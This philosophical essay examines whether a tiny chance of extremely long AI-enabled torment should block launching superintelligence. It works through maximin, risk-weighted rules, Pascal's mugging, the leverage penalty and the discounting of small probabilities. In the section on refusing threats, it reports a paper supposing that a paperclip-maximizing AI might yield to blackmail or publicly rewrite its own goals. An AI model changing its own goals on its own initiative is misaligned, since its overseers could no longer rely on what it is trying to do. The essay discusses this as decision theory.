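The launch example meets Gardiner's conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, at least where torment is concerned. It fails the condition about gains for anyone who wants the 1,360 extra years, though Haggstrom, who doubts that most people want those years so badly, might say it comes closer to passing. So for most people, Gardiner's test rules out maximin here, however realistic the torment is.

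But the condition about gains doesn't exclude torment when there is little to gain. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a slightly faster version of an AI system that people already use. Nobody can prove that the release won't somehow lead to a trillion years of torment. The probability is unknown, the gain is small and the outcome is unacceptable, so only the realism condition stops maximin from forbidding the release. The same is true of almost any minor decision.

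It is hard to say what "realistic" means without using probabilities, which are supposed to be unavailable. Buchak notes that anyone who applies maximin needs a threshold probability to decide which possibilities to include. Gardiner's defenders could reply that people can often recognise a credible threat without putting a number on it, for instance because every step in the causal story has a precedent. By that standard, decades of captivity under a ruler with advanced medicine might be realistic, but $10^{20}$ years of it would not be. There is no obvious cutoff in between, and the choice of cutoff matters a great deal because maximin decides by the worst outcome that passes the test and ignores any that just fails.

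Requiring outcomes to be realistic fixes one of maximin's two failures. It rules out the endless series of ever longer torments, so there is a worst outcome. But that outcome can still determine the choice even when all we know about its probability is that it is tiny.

### Sunstein's case for a limited maximin

One standard objection to maximin is that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, which don't exist under pure Knightian uncertainty. But he thinks such uncertainty is rare, and he concedes that the objection has some force when people can put bounds on a probability, for example if they know only that a disaster's chance is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Very long torments seem to be such a case. Hardly anyone could name the chance of a trillion-year torment, but most people would be confident that it is below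 1%, which is enough for the objection to have some force.

He also worries about what maximin would make us give up. A society that spent heavily to eliminate every hazard with an unknown chance of catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards that were very bad, though not catastrophic, and 90% likely. In practice, he says, following maximin for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would give up by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when the worst case is much worse and we would give up little to avoid it.

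This is a sensible way to handle ordinary disasters, but it works only if the worst case has a definite size. In the launch example, avoiding the worst case means giving up 1,360 years. If the torment can be arbitrarily long, the harm avoided is larger than any such loss, so the comparison always favours maximin. Sunstein's version therefore needs a limit on badness or a standard of realism like Gardiner's.

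### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Other philosophers give special weight to bad outcomes but still count the rest of the distribution. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is ambiguity-aversion, the view that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Either can support a rule that gives the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle.

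In the launch example, suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of torment is between zero and one in a thousand. An ambiguity-averse pessimist uses one in a thousand. If the risk of death is 10% and a year of torment cancels one good year, launching becomes the worse choice once $T$ passes about 1.2 million years. A pessimist who knows nothing about the chance has a range from zero to one and so acts as if torment were certain, which amounts to maximin. Oddly, poor evidence gives a possibility more influence, because knowing less usually widens the range and raises its top end. If badness has no limit, the rule is fanatical whenever the top of the range is above zero.

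For risk-avoidance, Buchak has an exact formula. She replaces each probability with a function $r$ of it, where $r(p)$ is the weight a person gives to the best share $p$ of the possible outcomes. Expected value is the special case $r(p) = p$. With $x$ as the risk of death, $h$ as the chance of torment and $w$ as the badness of a year of it, the value of launching is

$$1{,}400 \cdot r(1 - x - h) \;-\; w \times T \times \big[\,1 - r(1 - h)\,\big].$$

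One of her examples is $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, which gives 2.5% of the weight to the worst 1% of outcomes and 82% to the worst half. In her climate example, if there is no disaster, the industrious policy is worth 500 and the precautionary policy is worth 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected value (−25 against −100), but this function ranks the precautionary policy higher (about −248 against −763). Under this function, unlike under maximin, making a disaster less likely improves a policy. She tentatively suggests that this is close to the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. She also argues that people deciding for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, such as future generations, should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Maximin is more cautious than her limit allows because it gives no weight to the chance of something better.

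Her rule still doesn't avoid fanaticism if badness is unbounded. With $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, a one-in-a-million chance of torment gets a weight of about 2.5 in a million. Launching with a 10% risk of death then becomes the worse choice once $T$ passes about 410 million years, compared with 1.22 billion under expected value. The rule has the same problem for every risk-avoidant person on her account. Their functions curve so that $r(p)$ is never more than $p$, so the weight on torment, $1 - r(1 - h)$, is never less than $h$. Anyone more cautious than an expected-value maximizer is therefore at least as easily moved by a remote torment. Buchak writes that people should sacrifice a lot to reduce the risks of climate change, "but not without limit". Her rule does set a limit for a harm of fixed size, but that limit rises as the possible harm grows.

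One could avoid fanaticism by letting $r$ reach 1 at a probability slightly below 1, so that the worst sliver of outcomes gets no weight. But Buchak requires $r$ to be strictly increasing, since otherwise moving some probability from a bad outcome to a good one might not count as an improvement.

### Munthe's black hole

Precautions use up resources, so we have to ask when we have taken enough. The philosopher Christian Munthe argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019) that existential risks seem to leave no stopping point. Regulators can normally decide that they have studied a new drug for long enough, because at some stage reaching a decision matters more than extra certainty. But if the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, it is hard to see how reaching a decision could ever matter more than making sure. Each such risk would then swallow all the time and money available,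 like a black hole. Munthe compares this to Pascal's wager and asks why people who worry about existential risks don't attend mass in case hell exists.

Haggstrom answered that the chances of religious doctrines being true are too poorly supported to count, while the chances of existential risks are not. Munthe finds this threshold arbitrary. It also undercuts the original argument that the size of the harm makes even very uncertain dangers urgent. The problem extends beyond Munthe's theory of precaution. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which illustrate how hard it is to reconcile those versions with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

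In the launch example, the black hole would be a pause that never ends. On Bostrom's assumptions, superintelligence might have saved most of the people who died during it. Research during the pause could lower the estimated chance of torment but could never prove it is zero, so someone worried about unlimited torment would always have a reason to continue for another year.

Munthe offers two ways to avoid fanaticism. One is to identify an option that is "good enough" by some absolute standard, and to treat precautions beyond it as drastically harder to justify. If people already lived to 300, he suggests, almost no risk would be worth taking for an uncertain technology that might add a century or two. If life expectancy were 30 and the technology offered 40 or 50, no available option would be good enough. The dispute between Bostrom and Haggstrom might partly be about whether 40 more years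 each is good enough. Munthe admits that nobody has worked out the standard, and a relative one fails because an overwhelming danger would push it towards spending everything on precautions.

The other way out is practical. People rarely begin an ambitious project without a clear end in sight, and they tend to find reasons to continue once they have begun. Munthe therefore recommends fixing end-points and exit-points in advance. These can be somewhat arbitrary, because their purpose is to get reasonable precautions started and then to stop them. He finds this slightly more promising, and it is probably the more usable proposal. A government could set the length of a pause and the tests that would end it. But an exit-point limits what people do without answering the argument, because an official who still believed that the possible torment had no limit would have the same reason to extend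 the pause on its final day as on its first.

### Partying as if there were no tomorrow

Bostrom once drew the opposite lesson, remarking that maximin would imply partying as if there were no tomorrow. No policy can eliminate the risk of extinction, so extinction is a possible outcome of every option. If it is also the worst outcome, all options have the same worst case, and the only remaining difference is how much people enjoy the time before extinction.

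A commenter on an effective altruism forum objects that maximin, or a rule of minimizing the risk of very horrible outcomes, might instead favour work to prevent futures worse than extinction. Extinction is indeed not the worst possibility, but Bostrom's reasoning requires only that the worst outcome, whatever it is, remain possible whatever people do. If no policy can completely exclude the longest possible torment, the options tie again, and maximin favours work to prevent the torment no more than it favours partying.

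Unlike maximin, a rule of minimizing the risk of horrible outcomes uses probabilities, so it does favour making torment less likely. It rejects whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe and treats two options as equally acceptable if their chances of catastrophe are equal. Stewart, extending a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson, shows that even when people can compare only some probabilities, a rule of this kind conflicts with the plausible principle that making a good outcome more likely and a worse one less likely should be an improvement. Suppose two ways of launching carry the same chance of torment, but one is more likely to produce cures. By that principle it is the better option, but the rule treats the two as equally acceptable.

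Stewart grants that defenders could drop the part about equal chances and use other considerations to break ties. Even then, they would have to give up all 1,360 extra years to lower the chance of torment from two in a trillion to one in a trillion.

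## Is fear of AI torment a form of Pascal's mugging?

Someone who refuses to launch superintelligence because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of torment gives up a great deal to avoid something that almost certainly won't happen. A victim who pays the stranger in Pascal's mugging also acts on a tiny chance, and nearly everyone thinks paying would be silly. If the two cases are alike, whatever is wrong with paying the stranger may also be wrong with refusing to launch.

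### From the wager to the mugger

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God even if they doubt he exists. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," he wrote, in a passage that Kosonen (2022) quotes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The gain is eternal life, and the stake is a finite lifetime of religious observance. Other versions add hell as an infinite loss for the unbeliever. Any probability of such a loss, however small, then outweighs every finite sacrifice that belief requires.

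In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson look separately at the utilities in Pascal's wager, which may be infinite, and the probabilities, which may be extremely low, imprecise or undefined. One familiar objection uses the infinite utilities. There are many possible gods, and one might admit only atheists to heaven. If they all offer something infinite, it is easy to argue that the offers cancel out.

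The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, thought this dealt with the wager, so he rebuilt the problem with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.)

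The victim should think the mugger's claim extremely improbable. Under algorithmic probability, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, and describing a wizard who controls our world from outside would take many bits. But describing the number of victims takes very few, because a short program can compute it. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with a string of zeros after the decimal point as long as the Bible, and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability would barely change it.

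Yudkowsky was worried about an AI being the victim. A person would laugh the stranger off, but an AI that maximizes expected utility would not unless it was programmed to. He had discussed a variant of the problem with de Blanc and others in 2006, a year before the first of de Blanc's two papers.

Much of the philosophical literature builds instead on the dialogue in Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger promises a benefit. He first threatens Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to take Pascal's wallet and return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that the man would keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the larger payment is much less likely.

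The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and the offer at 100 in expectation, so he hands the wallet over. The order of the questions matters because Pascal had lowered his probability as the mugger promised more money, but this time he gave one probability for every promise before he knew its size.

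Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's number was too small to show the real problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he says he would happily give a random stranger less than one chance in $10^{18}$ of having the powers the mugger claims. The problem arises with numbers like a googolplex, a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros, because no sensible estimate of the complexity of the mugger's story could make it improbable enough to offset them. In this later version the mugger offers to save lives, but the original case was about a harm, so it can be compared directly with AI torment.

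### What carries over to AI

The mugger in Pascal's mugging offers only his word. With AI torment, we can examine causal accounts, such as how easily someone could copy a digital mind or how a cruel ruler might use advanced medicine. Evidence could count for or against each account, though it remains hard to explain how the longest torments could happen.

An argument can be a Pascal's mugging even if its premises are realistic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions will affect it.

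The stakes are easy to raise in both cases. The mugger can name a bigger number, and anyone thinking about torment can replace $T$ years with $10T$. But the mugger profits from naming a bigger number. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that even a mugger with real powers would do better to exaggerate them and ask for more money, so a huge claim is some reason to suspect a bluff. In the launch example, nobody is paid according to the size of $T$. A charity that raised money to prevent AI torment might have a motive to exaggerate it, and donors could reasonably allow for that.

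The mugging also depends on the probability falling more slowly than the stakes rise. The question about the bands, still unanswered, is whether this is true of AI torment. Yudkowsky thinks that ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, which has about $10^{80}$ atoms, should not cause this problem. But in the diverging case, torments far below the physical limit were enough to reverse the decision, so he is right about AI torment only if the probability falls quickly enough as the torments get worse within the physically possible range.

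Finally, the losses can be repeated. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend, Arnauld, who warns Pascal that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal is delighted, because that means even more expected utility. A government that refuses to launch superintelligence isn't dealing with a swindler, but repeated losses don't require one. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan makes Pascal an honest offer. He will toss a coin that is almost certain to land tails. If it does, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. If it lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. He repeats the offer every fifty years for a billion years, and the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts. A long line of governments, each refusing to launch because of the same remote chance of torment, might similarly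 give up something valuable every time and never get anything in return.

The fear of AI torment can rely on the same arithmetic as Pascal's mugging, but it involves no mugger. Replies to the arithmetic should therefore apply to both, while replies that depend on how muggers behave should be of little use against the fear of AI torment.

### Refusing threats

One reply is to refuse every such demand, whatever the expected value calculation shows. This makes sense because there is little reason to threaten someone who is known to refuse. Otherwise, as another commenter puts it, anyone could control the victim by making unfounded assertions with big enough numbers in them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies the idea to an AI that wants only to make paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe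 and threatens to eradicate paperclips unless the AI hands over some resources. A probability of $10^{-12}$ that the threat is real might be enough to make the AI give in. It could protect itself by publicly changing its goals so that giving in would be very bad by its own standards.

Miller and colleagues admit that blackmail is hard to define. If two players must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, a player who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer. But it is hard to say how this player differs from one who insists on $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

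A policy of refusal works by changing what other agents do. It could help with one route to torment, in which an AI or a government threatens to create suffering to get its way. Even then, the threatener has to know about the policy and take it into account, since one who makes threats regardless might carry them out. The policy does not prevent suffering that is a by-product of some other activity, or suffering inflicted by a sadist who makes no demands. In the launch example, the decision-maker's refusal to be moved by the torment would not reduce $h$.

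### Opposite muggers

The many-gods objection has a finite counterpart in Pascal's mugging. The stranger might kill all those people if the victim does pay, so perhaps the two possibilities cancel. One of Yudkowsky's commenters says that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could conceivably cause enormous suffering in some world outside ours. Nobody avoids typing it, because there is no reason to expect it to cause suffering rather than prevent it.

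Yudkowsky replies that the two chances would have to match almost perfectly to cancel out. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference between them dominates the decision, and what the mugger says he will do is surely some evidence, one way or the other. This seems right. The chances cancel exactly only when nothing connects the action to one result more than the other, as with the random keystrokes.

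Launching superintelligence differs from a random keystroke. Suppose launching has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to torment and never launching has a 999-in-a-billion chance, a difference of one in a billion. With the earlier figures (a 10% risk of death, and a year of torment that cancels one good year), launching becomes the worse option once the torment lasts more than about 1.22 trillion years, instead of 1.22 billion. Near-cancellation raises the critical length a thousandfold, but the length of the torment, $T$, can be larger still. If never launching were slightly more likely to lead to torment, the same calculation would favour launching.

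### The leverage penalty

Another reply is to lower the probability of a claim in proportion to its stakes. The economist Robin Hanson justified this by arguing that if the fate of $N$ people depends on one person, very few of those $N$ people can be the one in charge. Someone who knows nothing else about their position should therefore assume they have only about a $1/N$ chance of holding such power. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. A $1/N$ chance of affecting $N$ lives amounts to one expected life whatever $N$ is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

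The penalty can also make a person impossible to convince. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still refuses to believe that he can save a googolplex people, because overcoming the penalty would require around $10^{100}$ bits of evidence, more than anyone could take in. A physicist then shows the same victim simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. He has to reject them too, because they would allow humanity to have a googolplex descendants, which would give people today more influence than the penalty lets him believe in.

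Yudkowsky has a partial remedy. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the expected benefit of paying from one life to a billion. The victim should then pay the five dollars while still almost certain the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky admits he finds this unsatisfying and describes the whole problem as wide open. He also thinks the penalty must be combined with a second one on complicated hypotheses, because otherwise each possible number of lives adds about one expected life and the total is infinite.

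The bands in the launch example show the same thing if we count years of life and not just lives. Under a pure leverage penalty, torment that lasts ten times as long is a tenth as likely. This is exactly the borderline case, in which the sum of expected torment grows without limit but very slowly. If the first band has a chance of one in a million, the 85 bands that the universe has room for add about 0.085 years, or one month, of expected torment per person, which is far too little to stop a launch.

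This calculation leaves out the evidence. Yudkowsky considers a future with $10^{80}$ centuries of life, all depending on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. The penalty puts the probability that a given person is among those humans at about one in $10^{68}$. But 226 bits of evidence overcome that, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Looking around a room on Earth therefore provides enough evidence, unless a great many simulated people have the same experience. Even the largest torments the universe could compute would need fewer than 300 bits.

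So the penalty gives almost no protection against torments that are physically possible. The evidence shows only that people today may have influence over a vast future, and the chance that they will use it to bring about torment must be estimated on other grounds. The penalty matters for torments far beyond any known physical limit, which most resemble the mugger's threat.

### Mistakes about very small probabilities

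In his dialogue, Russell asks whether people should trust their estimates of such small chances. Arnauld points out that the difference between a probability of $10^{-16}$ and one of $10^{-19}$ can determine whether a deal is good, and no one can reliably tell them apart.

He imagines two equally common kinds of mugger, honest with a probability of $10^{-16}$ or $10^{-20}$, and a Pascal who can only guess which kind he has met. The mugger hears the guess and offers a reward that would be worth one and a half times the wallet if the guess were right. The true average probability is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ whatever Pascal guesses. If he guesses high, the offer is worth only about 0.75 of the wallet, so he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses low, the mugger has to promise far more, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets, so he should plan to accept it. He admits it is bizarre that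 Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem more trustworthy and pay those who seem less so.

Arnauld also shows why careful estimates might still be too high on average. If someone is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by a factor of ten, the overestimates are further from the truth in absolute terms. Suppose the true chance of torment is one in a million, and three analysts put it at one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Using their average, 3.7 in a million, would cut the critical length of torment from 1.22 billion years to about 330 million.

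This part of the dialogue matters most for AI because it needs no mugger. Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that prevent fevers and speculative machines that might benefit far more people. The donors' own estimates could mislead them, so they should lower the surprisingly high ones. Russell's characters find that this correction is always finite, so some stakes are still large enough to outweigh it.

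### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The most direct reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the eighteenth century for the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ tosses. The expected prize is infinite for the same reason as in the earlier case of a torment that might keep doubling in length. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) argues that people ought to discount small probabilities in this way, because expected-utility maximizers will sometimes needlessly end up poor and near death. Nicholas Smith had earlier defended the weaker view that a rational person may ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't have to.

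Kosonen compares several proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting 50 tails in a row. In the launch example, Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of torment, but Monton would count even a one-in-a-trillion chance. Monton thinks each individual can decide where to draw the line. That may be acceptable when people gamble with their own money, but Kosonen notes that it is less so when judging which prospects are morally better.

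Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring small chances. Evidence about very improbable outcomes is usually too coarse to support a precise probability, so it is sometimes reasonable to round the probability down to zero. This fits the later bands, since nothing we know could distinguish a chance of $10^{-15}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Rounding down is the opposite of the ambiguity aversion Buchak described, in which poor evidence makes a bad possibility count for more. Both seem natural reactions to ignorance, and someone already inclined to launch will probably prefer rounding down.

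### A million pathways

Suppose that a million different pathways lead from launching to torment, each with a chance of one in a million. In one of them a particular general seizes power. In another, two AI systems carry out threats against each other, and in another a company runs simulations without noticing that the simulated people suffer. Someone with Buffon's threshold ignores every pathway and launches. If the pathways are independent, however, the chance that at least one of them leads to torment is

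$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Anyone who wants to ignore a risk can divide it into outcomes that are each unlikely enough to ignore. They can list a coup with a chance of one in 1,000 as a hundred possible coups with different leaders and dates, each with a chance of one in 100,000. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game in which a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large $N$. If $N$ is 100,000, the player can lose at most a dollar and wins about $50,000 on average. But each result has a chance below one in 10,000, so a person who applied Buffon's threshold to each one would ignore them all.

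The obvious remedy is to group outcomes before discounting them. Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same whenever a person is indifferent between them, which would merge all the pathways to equally bad torments. But real torments would differ in length, if only by a day, so they would still count as separate outcomes. A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests merging neighbouring outcomes until each group is above the threshold. One still has to decide how wide to make the groups, and merging everything beyond a thousand years would keep even the longest torments in the calculation.

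A better version, which Kosonen calls stochastic discounting, uses the chance of an outcome *at least as bad* as a given one. It finds the worst outcome for which that chance is still above the threshold and treats anything worse as only that bad. The million pathways now count together, however finely one describes them.

In the diverging case of the launch example, each band is a fifth as likely as the one before. The chance of a torment in the 14th band or beyond is about one in a quadrillion, which is high enough to count under Monton's threshold, but the chance of reaching the 15th is too small. All longer torments are therefore treated as lasting $10^{16}$ years, the length in the 14th band. Expected torment is then about 18 years per person, far below the 1,220 needed to stop the launch. However, this assumes that a year of torment cancels one good year. If it outweighs a thousand,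 the expected torment outweighs about 18,000 good years per person, and launching is the worse choice. So a very unlikely torment can still determine the decision, even when a threshold removes the endless tail.

Whether the pathways add up depends on what they have in common. Kosonen points out that if a googolplex people each met the mugger and paid, the chance that any of them received the reward would still be tiny, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Many pathways to torment likewise depend on computer programs being able to suffer. If the chance of that were one in a million, a million pathways that all required it could not have a combined chance above one in a million. But few people who have thought about digital minds would put it so low, and some pathways, such as a ruler tormenting human beings, don't require digital minds.

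The same problem arises when many people each ignore a small probability. Kosonen discusses an imaginary donor whose $10,000 gift to AI safety lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion. On the same estimates, a billion dollars would lower it by one in 100,000. If every donor reasons separately and ignores such a small effect, they could fail to prevent a disaster that together they had a good chance of preventing. Kosonen thinks that people who discount small probabilities would have to consider what the whole group can do, which raises difficulties such as deciding who belongs to the group.

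Other versions of discounting have stranger problems. One compares each option with doing nothing and ignores improbable differences. Kosonen tests it with a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 3%. Option A pays $10 for the numbers 1 to 50 and $100 for 51. Option B is the same except that it pays $100 for 50, so it is never worse. Under this rule, neither option's chance of $100 counts, so A is worth $5.05 and B $5.00, and A is ranked higher. Stochastic discounting avoids this mistake but violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. (Roughly, if X is better than Y, a given chance of X should be better than the same chance of Y, all else equal.) A clever trader could therefore lead someone who uses stochastic discounting through a series of deals that ends in a certain loss.

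### The mugger and the warlord

Ignoring everything improbable also means ignoring some long shots that seem worth taking. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two requests for his pocket change. A shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. A warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the man, but he thinks any minimally considerate person would pay the warlord.

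Probability can't explain the difference, since both successes are extremely unlikely. Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles would be a rare event in the world as we understand it, whereas a successful spell would force us to abandon that understanding. On his view, a person may ignore an outcome if it happens only in models of the world that they scarcely believe. How strongly they believe each model has to matter, because serious physical theories disagree about what is possible. If someone found two theories equally credible, and a device in their garage would destroy the world under one of them, it would be wrong to switch it on just because that result is absurd under the other.

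By this standard, most of the torments in the launch example look more like snow than magic. Many philosophers take the possibility of conscious programs seriously, and keeping a computer running for a very long time requires no new laws of nature. Torments that exceed the limit on computation in our universe would require physics that few people have much confidence in, such as the creation of baby universes. Kaczmarek's principle would let a decision-maker ignore those torments, but it would leave the 85 or so bands below the limit, so it doesn't prevent fanaticism. He doesn't claim that it does. He aims to show that fanatics are no more vulnerable to muggers than anyone else.

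Still, the warlord's offer is easier to judge than the risk of AI torment. The offer involves a fixed number of children, and weather records give a rough idea of how often it snows in Los Angeles. The torment could last any number of years, and its probability is mostly guesswork, even if the scenario involves no magic.

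## What does it cost to reject negative fanaticism, or to accept it?

Many people reject negative fanaticism as soon as they understand it, because it seems absurd to give up centuries of healthy life to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of torment, however long the torment might last. But anyone who rejects it must also abandon other beliefs that are hard to give up, some of which Beckstead and Thomas identify. They write mainly about gains, such as extra years of happy life, and only outline the argument for losses, which is much the same.

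### The devil's offers in reverse

In one thought experiment, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in return for a 0.1% cut in the probability that the ticket works. Each offer seems well worth taking, so the person takes 50,000 of them, ends up with a ticket that almost certainly won't work, and dies that night.

For suffering, the offers work in reverse. Suppose a woman holds a ticket that gives her a chance of less than one in $10^{21}$ of $10^{50{,}000}$ years of suffering and has no other effect. The devil offers to cut the suffering to a tenth if she accepts a relative increase in risk of about 0.1% (a 10% risk, for example, would become 10.01%). She accepts, and he keeps repeating the offer.

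| Trades so far | Years of suffering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | about 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 25,000 | $10^{25{,}000}$ | about 1 in 73 billion |
| 45,397 | $10^{4{,}603}$ | 1% |
| 49,307 | $10^{693}$ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 100% |

Every trade removes 90% of the suffering for almost no extra risk, yet she starts out almost perfectly safe and ends up with a year of suffering for certain. If she thinks the last ticket is better than the first, she accepts negative fanaticism. If she refuses one of the trades, she accepts negative timidity, because she keeps ten times as much suffering to avoid a 0.1% rise in the risk, and would do so however large the difference in suffering. Otherwise she must say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B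 is better than C, A is better than C.

The exact numbers don't matter. Suppose negative timidity is false. Then for any loss, at any probability, there is some larger loss that would be worse even at a slightly lower probability. Starting from one certain year of suffering, we can build a chain of ever worse prospects whose probabilities fall, in a finite number of steps, below any level we choose. By transitivity, the certain year is better than the prospect at the end of the chain, which is negative fanaticism. (One might worry that the steps could shrink and never get past some threshold. But a small enough cut counts as slight at the threshold too, so one step can reach it and the next can go below it.)

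The story does involve more suffering than any known universe could contain. If there is room for only about $10^{97}$ years of experience, only the woman's last 97 trades are physically possible, and her risk is already 91% when they begin. To raise the risk from one in a trillion to certainty within that limit, the devil would have to increase it by about a third each time he cut the suffering tenfold. Such trades would still greatly reduce expected suffering, but refusing one would be less obviously a mistake. The puzzle is therefore strongest for people who give some probability to worlds without the limit.

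Giving up transitivity could also lose a person money. Someone who preferred each new ticket to the one before, but the original ticket to the last one, might pay a small fee for every trade and another to get the original back. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think readers could fairly become more confident in doing so after seeing how bad the alternatives are.

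### Why timidity looks worse for suffering

For many kinds of value, Beckstead and Thomas find negative fanaticism and negative timidity roughly as counterintuitive as the positive versions. But they think their arguments weigh "especially heavily against negative timidity". One reason is that they doubt the badness of suffering has a limit. Another is that timidity about gains is at least cautious, whereas timidity about losses leads people to take terrible risks.

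Suppose two options each carry a 50% chance of torment, decided by a fair coin. Under the first, heads brings $10^{10}$ years of torment and tails brings an hour of happiness. Under the second, heads brings $10^{80}$ years of torment and tails brings an hour and one second of happiness. If $10^{10}$ years of torment is already almost as bad as anything can be, the extra second of happiness could make the second option better. This applies their example about gains to losses.

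People who ignore probabilities below some tiny threshold can avoid this result, since a coin toss is far above it. But they would have to say that $10^{80}$ lives of torment, at a probability just below the threshold, are no worse than a single such life at a probability just above it.

A longer argument shows that timidity is hard to defend even when the original harm is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 1,000 people will suffer. Now change that 10% so that 10,000 people suffer in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 suffer in the remaining one. This is clearly worse. Then repeat this kind of change, each time multiplying the larger group by ten and sparing one more person in the rare case. After 1,000 changes in total, there is a 9.9% chance that $10^{1{,}003}$ people will suffer and a 90.1% chance that nobody will. Someone who thinks this is no worse than the original risk must think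 that, at some step, sparing one person in the rare case makes up for ten times as many victims in a case 99 times as likely.

### A distant galaxy

The next argument concerns people we cannot affect. Suppose there is a chance $p$ that $n$ people in a distant galaxy will suffer torment, whatever anyone does here. We must choose between two risks of our own. In the table, $N$ is a trillion times $n$, and $p$ is more than a trillion times $q$.

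| | Chance $p$ | Chance $q$ | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims in the distant galaxy | $n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Victims here, smaller risk | 0 | $n$ | 0 |
| Victims here, larger risk | $N$ | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the smaller risk | $n$ | $n$ | 0 |
| Total with the larger risk | $n + N$ | 0 | 0 |

The larger risk is clearly worse for people here, because it exposes a trillion times as many of them to more than a trillion times the chance of torment. But when we add the other galaxy, the smaller risk becomes a chance of $p + q$ that $n$ people suffer, and the larger risk becomes a slightly lower chance, $p$, that $n + N$ people do. Negative timidity implies that, in some case like this, the larger risk is not worse. The reason would be torment in another galaxy, which nobody here can prevent or cause.

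Russell points out that this argument relies on a general principle he calls separability. Under this principle, if one prospect is better than another, it must still be better after we add the same distant events to both.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020) concludes from arguments like these in *In defense of fanaticism* that we should accept fanaticism, because "the cure is worse than the disease". He also writes about gains, but most of his argument can be restated in terms of suffering.

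One of Wilkinson's arguments is a dilemma about scale. Suppose someone thinks that no torment, however long, is bad enough at a one-in-a-trillion chance to be worse than one certain year of it. They must also decide whether a long enough torment at that chance would be worse than one certain second. If it would, multiplying all the durations by the number of seconds in a year changes the ranking, even though the choice has the same structure. If it would not, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no length of torment at the lower probability is worse than a second of torment at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. But people who think badness has a limit already expect scale to matter, so the dilemma is probably more troubling for people who ignore small probabilities.

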